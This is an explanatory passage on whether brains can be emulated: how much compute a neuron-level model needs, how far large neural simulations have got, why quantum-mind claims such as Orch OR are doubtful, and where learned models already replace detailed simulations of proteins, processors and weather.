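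Most critics have concentrated on decoherence. Anything in the surroundings that interacts with a particle in a way that depends on its position effectively destroys a superposition of two positions. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would each be both inside and outside the cell. Tegmark calculated that collisions would destroy this state in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule, he got 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes involved in thinking take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, so he concluded that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with non-quantum models of neurons.

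Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. Tegmark assumed that the superposed states were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule, while Orch OR requires a separation of only about the width of an atomic nucleus. With this and other changes, they calculated that a superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that ordered water and a gel of protein around the microtubules might extend this to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. But they agreed with Tegmark that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing.

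Other physicists do not fully accept either side's account. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, but argued that Tegmark had not ruled out every quantum model of the brain. In *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025) used their own model to calculate a decoherence time of about 10⁻⁶ seconds, and proposed experiments to test it.

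Orch OR has also changed. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that collapses occurred every 25 milliseconds in the original version, but can occur every 10⁻⁷ seconds in a 2014 version. Such a brief superposition is easier to protect, but the theory's supporters then have to connect ten million collapses per second with thoughts and perceptions that take hundreds of milliseconds. They suggest that slightly different vibrations in neighbouring microtubules combine into slower beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

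Experiments have found unusual optical effects in microtubules, mostly outside living brains. After absorbing light, microtubules transfer the energy about 6.6 nanometres, and according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, two anaesthetics reduce that distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Ma and Wang consider quantum effects a more natural explanation than energy hopping at random between molecules. But energy transfer over a few nanometres does not show that microtubules perform computations that influence thought.

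Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested whether microtubules play a role in anaesthesia. Eight rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under isoflurane after receiving a drug that stabilises microtubules. All the sessions with the drug came after those without it, so the rats might have developed a tolerance to isoflurane. In four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds, over a longer series of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the increase in the treated rats.

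Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly confirmed the effect. But both results can be explained without quantum effects, since microtubules also transport materials inside neurons. Isoflurane also has other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that mice resist the anaesthetic if they have an altered version of an ordinary calcium channel that isoflurane cannot activate.

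Matthew Fisher's rival proposal locates the quantum states in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. It implies that calcium isotopes with different nuclear properties might affect consciousness differently. Ma and Wang describe a test in which researchers injected two such isotopes into the brains of anaesthetised mice and found no significant difference. They also report that nobody has independently replicated a claim that MRI had detected quantum entanglement in human brains.

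These experiments leave open whether microtubules matter in anaesthesia, but they provide no good evidence that brains do quantum computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a brain has about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored one qubit in a joint state, a digital computer would have to track 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ amplitudes, so people would need a quantum computer to simulate the brain. They thought it very unlikely that brains compute this way. They also doubted that evolution would have produced a large brain whose neurons use a lot of energy if the microtubules inside each cell already had such enormous computing power.

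### The claim that thought is uncomputable

Penrose makes a stronger claim than that brains use quantum mechanics. Following J. R. Lucas, he argues that no computer program can match human mathematical understanding. The argument uses Gödel's theorem:

1. Suppose that some program *F* can prove exactly the mathematical statements that a human mathematician can establish.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* cannot prove this statement".
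3. If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then *F* cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.
4. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that *F* cannot, which contradicts the first step.

Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the fourth step is the weak point. Gödel's theorem shows only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can generally prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician would have to know that *F* is consistent. But a program that matched a human mathematician would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell just by looking at it that it never contradicts itself. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that matched one perfectly might be inconsistent.

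If the argument did succeed, adding detail to a model would not help, because a particle-level simulation is also a program. Quantum computing would not help either, since a quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore needs the collapse of superpositions to follow some unknown law that no computer can calculate. Longer decoherence times would make Orch OR more plausible, but they would not be evidence for such a law.

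Other researchers have looked for uncomputable powers in continuous quantities. Hava Siegelmann showed that a neural network could compute things a Turing machine cannot if the strengths of its connections were real numbers with infinitely many digits. Broersma and colleagues object that this confuses a mathematical model with the thing it describes. Biologists may use a continuous number for the size of an animal population without implying that fractions of an animal exist. Noise in a brain drowns out all but the first few digits of any quantity, so the rest could hardly affect what a neuron does.

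### How to test whether a level is enough

At the 2007 workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom informally asked participants which level of detail an emulation would need. Most chose levels 4 to 6, which run from spiking networks to concentrations of small molecules. Two thought a coarser model might do. Another two thought early emulations might have to track protein complexes, although later ones could mostly use levels 4 and 5. The participants were a small, invited group, and many had a professional interest in brain emulation. The estimated computing power differs by a factor of ten million between levels 4 and 6, so even their consensus leaves the amount needed very uncertain.

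An experiment on a small piece of brain tissue, or on a small animal, could provide better evidence:

1. Researchers present the same stimulus many times and record how much the responses vary.
2. They build a model at the chosen level from separate measurements, without adjusting it to fit those responses.
3. They give the model new stimuli and compare its responses with the real ones. If the model differs from the tissue no more than the tissue differs from itself, it passes.
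4. They add the next level of detail. If the predictions don't improve, the extra detail was unnecessary for that behaviour.

The test would have to last long enough to include learning, sleep and the effects of drugs, because a model without slow chemistry might perform perfectly for ten seconds and fail after an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly say that a complete emulation should show the full range of behaviour and learning of its species, and that its activity should resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other. For example, an emulation made from a brain scan of a mouse that had learned a maze should know the way through it.

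A failed test would be harder to interpret, since the model might have the right level of detail but contain bad measurements. To rule out measurement error, researchers could first use a detailed simulation in place of the tissue. They would know every value in the simulation exactly, so if a coarser model built from those values still gave the wrong responses, the cause would be the missing detail.

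## How much computation does a neuron-level model need, and how fast do today's models run?

Most estimates of the computing power needed to model a human brain's neurons and synapses fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a millionfold range. The fastest listed supercomputer does about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so even at the top of this range the calculation might run only about five times slower than real time. A particle-level simulation on the same machine would run about 5 × 10²⁴ times slower than real time. But actual simulations of neurons have been much slower than operation counts suggest.

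### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to find a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. He was not looking for the smallest possible number. He compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which tells a builder how many bricks are enough to cross the river but not how few would do. He used four methods:

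- The **mechanistic method** adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- The **functional method** starts from a program that already does the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales up its computation to the whole brain.
- The **limit method** uses the brain's energy supply to calculate a ceiling.
- The **communication method** compares how much information the brain moves around with how much computers move.

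Carlsmith gave the most weight to the mechanistic method. He discussed the communication method only briefly and had not checked the estimates it produces. In one of them, AI Impacts estimates that the brain sends between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ signals along its connections per second. Computers that move data at that rate typically do 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The limit method relies on Landauer's minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. At 20 watts, the brain can erase at most:

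20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If a computer needs no more than one FLOP to replace each bit erasure, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the brain's abilities require more than this, but he didn't consider the argument conclusive. Its weak point is the assumption of one FLOP per erasure, because a digital computer may need many operations to imitate what physics does without any calculation. Calculating the motion of every molecule in the same 20-watt brain would take about 10⁴³ FLOP/s. The 7 × 10²¹ limit therefore applies only if most of that motion plays no part in thinking.

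### Adding up the signals

The main calculation in the mechanistic method is:

synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal = FLOP/s

Carlsmith's low and high values give:

- Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. On average, neurons fire less often than many earlier authors assumed. Some can fire more than 100 times per second, but the brain doesn't have the energy for all of them to do so. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire on average about once every six seconds. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

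The low value of one FLOP per signal assumes that a spike arriving at a synapse just raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. This arithmetic doesn't need to be precise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be adequate. The high value of 100 FLOP allows for complications such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated at 40 FLOP.

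Each neuron also has to "decide" when to fire. Carlsmith estimated the computation this would take with models of increasing detail:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking neuron | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for a neuron without branches | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
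| Deep network fitted to a detailed neuron model | 10⁷ | 1 ms | 10²¹ |
| The detailed neuron model itself | About 10¹⁰ per ms | Not given | 10²⁴ (very rough) |

He thought the Hodgkin-Huxley equations were probably more than enough, so he used the first three rows as his range, which again runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

Learning takes more computation, because synapses change with experience. The standard method for training artificial networks takes about twice as much computation per step as running them. Simpler rules, which strengthen a synapse based on the activity of the neurons it connects, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Carlsmith concluded that 1 to 100 FLOP per signal would probably be enough for learning too, but he called this one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain may also adjust its ion channels as it learns,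 which far outnumber its synapses.

Carlsmith expected other signals to add little to the computation needed. Neuropeptides spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells, and a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy.

He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and saw an under 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These were personal judgements, and he warned that his choice of experts probably favoured low estimates.

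### Silent synapses

Carlsmith counts an operation only when a signal arrives. Many simulators instead update every synapse at every time step, even when no signal has arrived. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for a spiking network, with ten operations per update, give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

A later estimate by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) is also much higher than Carlsmith's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their longer report, puts the requirement for a human-scale model at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Carlsmith's middle figure. This is the computation needed to run a biological model of the brain, whereas Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough to match the brain's abilities by any means. If synapses are silent most of the time, a program that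 skips the silent ones could remove much of the difference. It would still have to find the active ones in memory, which takes time but few FLOP.

Carlsmith also gave reasons why his range might be too high. Suppose someone who didn't understand computer chips applied the mechanistic method to an Nvidia V100. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Local networks of thousands of neurons, for instance, often behave as if only about ten independent quantities were changing.

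The same ignorance could make an estimate too low. If synapses or branches do complicated calculations that simple models omit, counting only the signals between neurons would miss most of the computation.

### How complicated is a single neuron?

A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, which can do some calculation of their own. In the simplest model, a neuron adds up all its inputs and applies one nonlinear rule, such as firing only above a threshold. With 1,000 inputs, this takes 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 operations for the rule, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, and each branch applies its own rule to 100 inputs before passing on the result, the total is 1,120 operations, only 11% more.

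Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more branching points than inputs. Carlsmith therefore argued that branches multiply the work by at most about 11, provided that each branch follows a simple rule and the program would otherwise do one operation per input at every time step. Compared with an estimate that counts only arriving signals, the extra work could be 100 or 1,000 times greater, because the branches might need updating even when few signals arrive.

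One way to measure a neuron's complexity is to train an artificial network to predict its output. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed neuron model, compared with 82% for a single-layer network.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London set a harder test that required predictions for every millisecond. They fed random inputs to 1,278 synapses on a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained deep networks to predict the model neuron's voltage and spikes. In the version published in 2021, this took networks of five to eight layers. A seven-layer network in their 2020 preprint explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and predicted the spikes very accurately.

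Most of the difficulty came from one kind of synaptic channel, the NMDA receptor. It lets much current through only if the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on nearby inputs. When the researchers removed these channels from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculated the computation needed to run the seven-layer network. Its first layer has about 5.7 million connection weights, and the other six have 3.4 million in total. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, so the network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the whole brain.

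He didn't treat this as strong evidence for such a high requirement, partly because a smaller network might do equally well. Aaron Spieler and colleagues supported this objection in 2023 when they introduced the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron. It has internal variables that fade at different speeds, and a small network that updates them using the latest inputs. It matched the same detailed neuron model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about nine million weights in the seven-layer network.

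If each of 10,000 parameters takes two operations per millisecond, one ELM neuron needs 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, and 10¹¹ neurons need 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The better approximation reduces the estimate by a factor of 1,000, to about the speed of the fastest supercomputer. A smaller model might reduce it further.

Human neurons may be harder to approximate. In 2024 Ido Aizenbud, Segev, London and others used a similar method to compare models of human and rat neurons, and found the human ones more complex. Both results are limited because the networks imitated computer models of neurons rather than living cells. Nobody can yet control or record all of a living neuron's inputs at once, so nobody knows how well the detailed models would predict its output.

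A neuron can also be hard to predict without doing sophisticated computation. Carlsmith pointed out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing directly what a real neuron can compute, by teaching it a task that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits.

### What large simulations have achieved

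In 2013 a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of the connections in a human brain. io9's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity* reported that the run used 82,944 processors and was 2,400 times slower than real time. The team connected the neurons at random, so the run tested the software and the machine, and its results could not be compared with any real animal's brain activity.

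The K computer could do about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so in 40 minutes it could have done 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or more than two million for each synapse. Carlsmith's highest budget allows 100 per synapse per simulated second. Most of the machine's arithmetic capacity must have gone unused, because a spike affects thousands of synapses whose records are scattered across memory, and processors take far longer to fetch those records than to do the arithmetic.

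Later teams built larger networks and ran them faster. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues used the K computer to simulate 68 billion neurons of a human-sized cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. They reported in 2020 that the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The simulated activity resembled recordings from animals during an eye-movement reflex.

A team led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in Shanghai published a model in 2024 with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The team used MRI scans to set the connections between regions. The model reproduced the slow changes in blood oxygen that such scanners measure, but the team had adjusted it to fit those signals. Each point in a scan also averages over a huge number of neurons, so a model could match the scan well and still have almost every individual neuron wrong. The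 team's model had only about 550 synapses per neuron, while a real brain has thousands.

In 2025 Yamazaki's group, the Allen Institute in Seattle and other partners simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. They used far fewer neurons but modelled each one in detail, dividing it into many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. The simulation took up to 32 seconds for each second of activity.

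| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown factor | How the team set the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network (2013) | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | K computer | 2,400 | At random |
| Small patch of cortex (2022) | 77,000 | 300 million | Two servers | About 0.5 | From average connection rates |
| Human-sized network (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | About 65–119 | From MRI scans |
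| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | Up to 32 | From data on cell types and connections |

Anno Kurth and colleagues simulated a small patch of brain tissue at almost twice the speed of the living tissue. Realistic spiking networks can therefore already run in real time at small scales, although a patch this size can't do much that anyone would recognise as thinking.

The mouse simulation is the most biologically detailed in the table, and it shows how much computing power such detail requires. Fugaku does about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If a simulation of 86 billion neurons used the hardware as inefficiently as this one of nine million did, it would need about 10²³ FLOP/s to run in real time, which is more than the limit method's ceiling. The simulated cortex also couldn't learn, because its synapses never changed, and nobody could compare all of its activity with that of a living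 cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest recordings cover about a million of a mouse's cortical neurons, and the imaging method used is too slow to pick out every spike.

### Memory and messages

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed to simulate whole mammalian brains in real time:

| Brain | Neurons | Memory | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1–2 terabytes | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ |
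| Human | About 86 billion | 1,000–3,000 terabytes | About 10¹⁹ |

El Capitan has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, so it could hold the human model. A machine that does 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would, at full efficiency, run the model about five times slower than real time. But Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between processors, rather than arithmetic, as the main hardware bottlenecks.

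An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at low precision, which is Carlsmith's middle estimate for a whole brain. But it has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing a 1,000-terabyte model of a human brain would take at least 12,500 of them. The chips would also have to exchange spikes at every time step. To run in real time, they would need to finish 1,000 to 10,000 steps per second, including the time spent exchanging spikes.

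Running a neuron-level model in real time across thousands of chips is difficult, but it takes far fewer steps per second than the 10¹⁵ that a particle-level simulation would need. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the speed of light does not rule out a real-time model that fills an entire data centre.

### Fly brains and the missing data

A fast simulation is useful only if its neurons and connections are right. The adult fruit fly is the best test so far, because researchers have mapped the wiring of its whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A single GPU can simulate a nervous system of this size.

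Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage, which gradually leaks away, and fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. The team set the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of synapses between the two neurons by a single constant for the whole brain, and used the likely neurotransmitter to decide whether the connection excites or inhibits. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The team tested further predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies. The model also gave useful predictions about the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

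This is much better evidence than a match with a brain scan, because the team checked individual neurons and intervened in real animals. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a stimulus. The model leaves out neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger, and its neurons stay silent until somebody activates them, so it doesn't reproduce how a fly spends its day.

Researchers can sometimes fill in missing values by training a model. Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown properties of its neurons until it could detect motion. The simulated neurons then behaved much like real ones, matching results from 26 earlier studies. The method worked because the researchers knew the circuit's function, which is rarely known for circuits deeper in the brain.

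Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the shortage of data is a more fundamental limitation than the hardware. Building a model requires data on both how the neurons are connected and how they behave, preferably from the same animal. Such paired datasets are extremely rare. Recordings alone often can't make up for the molecular detail missing from wiring maps, because many different sets of parameter values would produce the same activity. Researchers therefore also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes.

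The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported scientists' estimates that a full emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish could take three to eight years, and that a human one is probably a few decades away. These estimates call for caution, both because many of the people best placed to make them also work on these projects and because of the history of the simplest case.

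### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. Computers have long been fast enough to run a neuron-level model of it. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations take 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, so the whole nervous system needs about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, far less than a mobile phone can do. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate the animal, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

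BAAIWorm, a Chinese model published in 2024, connects a worm's simulated neurons to a simulated body in simulated fluid. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does, but it can't learn because the connections between its neurons are fixed. A living worm can learn to avoid a smell that it associates with harmful bacteria.

The map shows where the worm's neurons touch but not how strongly they affect one another, and often not whether a connection excites or inhibits. Many neurons send signals that vary smoothly in strength, so a model can't reduce them to standard spikes. The neurons also communicate through neuropeptides that travel outside the mapped connections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that single-cell recordings exist for only about half of the worm's neurons.

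More recordings might not be enough if researchers don't know how to interpret them. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. They could observe every transistor and switch off any of them, but the methods failed to reveal how the chip processes information. The simulation could run video games because its builders knew the rule each transistor follows and how all the transistors were connected. The worm's modellers know most of the connections between its neurons but still lack many of the rules the neurons follow.

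## Where has a cheaper method already replaced a low-level simulation?

In several fields, programmers and scientists already use faster programs in place of slow, detailed simulations. For a microprocessor, the faster program gives the same results as the detailed simulation. For proteins and the weather, the results are approximate, and least reliable where the program had little training data.

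### A processor without its transistors

The MOS 6502 was the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari VCS games console. The Visual 6502 project reconstructed the 6502's circuit from a physical chip. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how the project's members removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wires between 3,510 transistors. They inferred another 1,018 transistors from the layout.

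A simulator can then treat each transistor as a switch. Every time the chip's clock changes, it does the following:

1. It finds the groups of wires that are joined by switches in the "on" position.
2. It sets each group to a high or low voltage, depending on what the group touches.
3. It flips any switches that those wires control.
4. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

Jonas and Kording used a version optimised for speed, which simulated 1,000 clock cycles per second. The Atari's processor ran at about 1.19 million cycles per second, so the simulation was about 1,200 times slower. At that speed, ten seconds of *Donkey Kong* take more than three hours to simulate.

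An ordinary emulator follows the chip's instruction set, the list of operations in its manual, without simulating the transistors. If the next instruction adds a number to a register, the emulator does one addition and updates a few status bits. Suppose this takes a modern processor 50 of its own clock ticks. At 3 billion ticks per second, the emulator runs 60 million instructions per second, while the Atari ran roughly 340,000. By this rough estimate, the emulator is nearly 200 times faster than the real chip and 200,000 times faster than the transistor simulation.

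Ordinary software runs the same either way, because the chip's logic gates remove small electrical disturbances and its clock leaves enough time for the voltages to settle before the next tick. The bits at one tick therefore determine the bits at the next.

The electronics do affect a chip's behavior in a few cases. NESdev Wiki's *Visual circuit tutorial* explains that some chips store values as electric charge, which leaks away, so these chips go wrong if the clock runs too slowly. The 6502's manual also defined only 151 of the chip's 256 possible instruction codes. Some of the others make two parts of the chip put conflicting values on the same wires. The result can vary with the individual chip and its temperature, so an emulator's author has to pick one. Timing matters too, because Atari games drew the picture line by line as the television's beam moved across the screen. An emulator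 that did the right arithmetic but miscounted the clock cycles would scramble the image.

An emulator also can't be used for experiments on individual transistors, because it doesn't represent them. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in their simulation one at a time and found 1,560 whose loss stopped all three games they tested.

However, a transistor-level simulation can also be fast. NESdev Wiki's *6502* describes a version of the simulation that ran in real time on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, and replaced the processor in a Commodore 64 and other working computers. An FPGA can update thousands of switches at once, while a program on an ordinary computer has to work through them a few at a time.

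### Proteins without the folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Molecular dynamics can in principle calculate the folding, but many proteins take a second or more to fold. At Anton 3's rate of 100 microseconds of simulated time per day, simulating one second would take 27 years.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. It compares the protein's sequence of amino acids with those of related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network trained on experimentally measured structures combines many such clues and outputs the positions of the atoms. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's second version predicted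 the position of the protein's backbone with a median error of about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom. A prediction usually takes minutes or hours on a single GPU. For most proteins, the speedup can't be measured because nobody has completed a simulation of the folding.

AlphaFold normally predicts a single shape for a protein, but real proteins move between several. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's BioEmu, which generates many shapes and is designed to produce each one as often as the real protein would adopt it. It starts from random positions and removes the randomness in 30 to 50 steps. These steps don't correspond to moments in time, so they don't show how the protein moves.

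Lewis and colleagues compared BioEmu with simulations of 12 small, fast-folding proteins that D. E. Shaw Research had run on an earlier Anton machine. For each protein, they tested a version of the model trained on the other 11. The simulations would have taken between 2,000 and more than 100,000 hours on a single GPU. BioEmu generated 10,000 shapes in between less than a minute and about an hour, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

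BioEmu's average error relative to molecular dynamics was 0.74 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size makes the relative probability of two shapes wrong by a factor of about 3.5. Molecular dynamics is itself an approximation, and Lewis and colleagues note that two of its standard force models can disagree by about as much.

BioEmu takes little compute to run, but producing its training data took a lot. Lewis and colleagues trained the main model on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion from thousands of proteins, along with AlphaFold's predictions and about 500,000 measurements of how stable proteins are. When they trained a version on fewer proteins, its errors grew. They expect people to keep using molecular dynamics, but increasingly to produce training data and check results.

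The model also reproduces the gaps and biases in its training data. Some proteins have pockets that open to hold a small molecule. BioEmu found the open shape in 86% of test cases but the empty protein's usual shape in only 56%. Lewis and colleagues suspect this is because databases often contain many structures of the same protein with a molecule attached and only a few without. The training data also left out cell membranes, so the model's predictions can't be relied on for ion channels, which sit in them. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) adds that if the predicted structure BioEmu starts from is wrong, the whole set of shapes it generates can be wrong too.

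*BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also predicts motion. Given a protein's current shape and a length of time, the model generates a shape that the protein might have at the end of that time. Each prediction takes the same amount of computation whether it covers a nanosecond or five microseconds. Molecular dynamics would need five billion femtosecond steps to cover five microseconds. The model doesn't represent the surrounding water, but it has learned water's usual effects from simulations that included it.

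In one test, Gastegger and colleagues placed a floppy protein fragment called PUMA next to its partner, MCL-1, and ran BioEmu2 500 times for 6.5 simulated milliseconds each. PUMA folded and bound to MCL-1 in 78% of the runs. But nearly all of the training data on motion came from simulations no longer than a microsecond, so Gastegger and colleagues treat predictions about slower processes as hypotheses to test. BioEmu2 also produces only about half of the states seen in molecular dynamics simulations of proteins and protein complexes.

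### Two shortcuts in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters made their largest reduction in computation long before machine learning. A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into cells several kilometres wide and applies the equations of fluid motion to them, without tracking individual molecules. The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules, so even one operation per molecule per femtosecond would require 10⁵⁹ operations per simulated second. A ten-day forecast that took an hour on a computer running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would use about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per simulated second, which is less by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

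Physicists worked out the equations behind this shortcut from theory in the 18th and 19th centuries, when many still doubted that molecules existed. The equations work because air has scale separation, meaning its winds are far larger than the motions of its molecules. Forecasters still use rough formulas for what the equations don't cover, such as clouds and small gusts that fit inside a single grid cell.

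Learned models also replace the equations. GraphCast, for example, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts its state six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Google DeepMind trained it on a record of about 40 years of past weather, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had made by combining observations with its own physics-based model. GraphCast too therefore learned partly from a simulation that needs more computation.

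A learned model can produce a weather forecast in minutes on one GPU, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer. In July 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that show what might happen. It reported at the time that the system used about 1,000 times less energy than its physics-based ensemble and was more than ten times faster. The comparison favours the learned system because its grid was coarser, with points about 31 kilometres apart instead of 9.

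Learned forecasts are also often more accurate. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's learned ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, GenCast's error was 17% lower than the ECMWF ensemble's by a standard measure, and WeatherNext 2's was 25% lower.

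Wessel and colleagues found that learned weather models missed fewer heat records than a physics-based ensemble, although people had long suspected that learned models would fail on extremes, which are rare in their training data. Of the temperatures that broke the local record for that month and time of day, between 39% and 45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so many of its misses came from forecasts that were too similar to one another. Even after the correction, it did worse than the learned models on broader scores for extremes.

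An earlier 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that physics-based models forecast records better. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the type of forecast the study compared. Many learned models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise the squared error. If tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 30 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 35 has the lowest expected squared error, so such a model would miss the record of 40. A single run of a physics-based model would produce one of the possible outcomes, so it would sometimes predict the record correctly.

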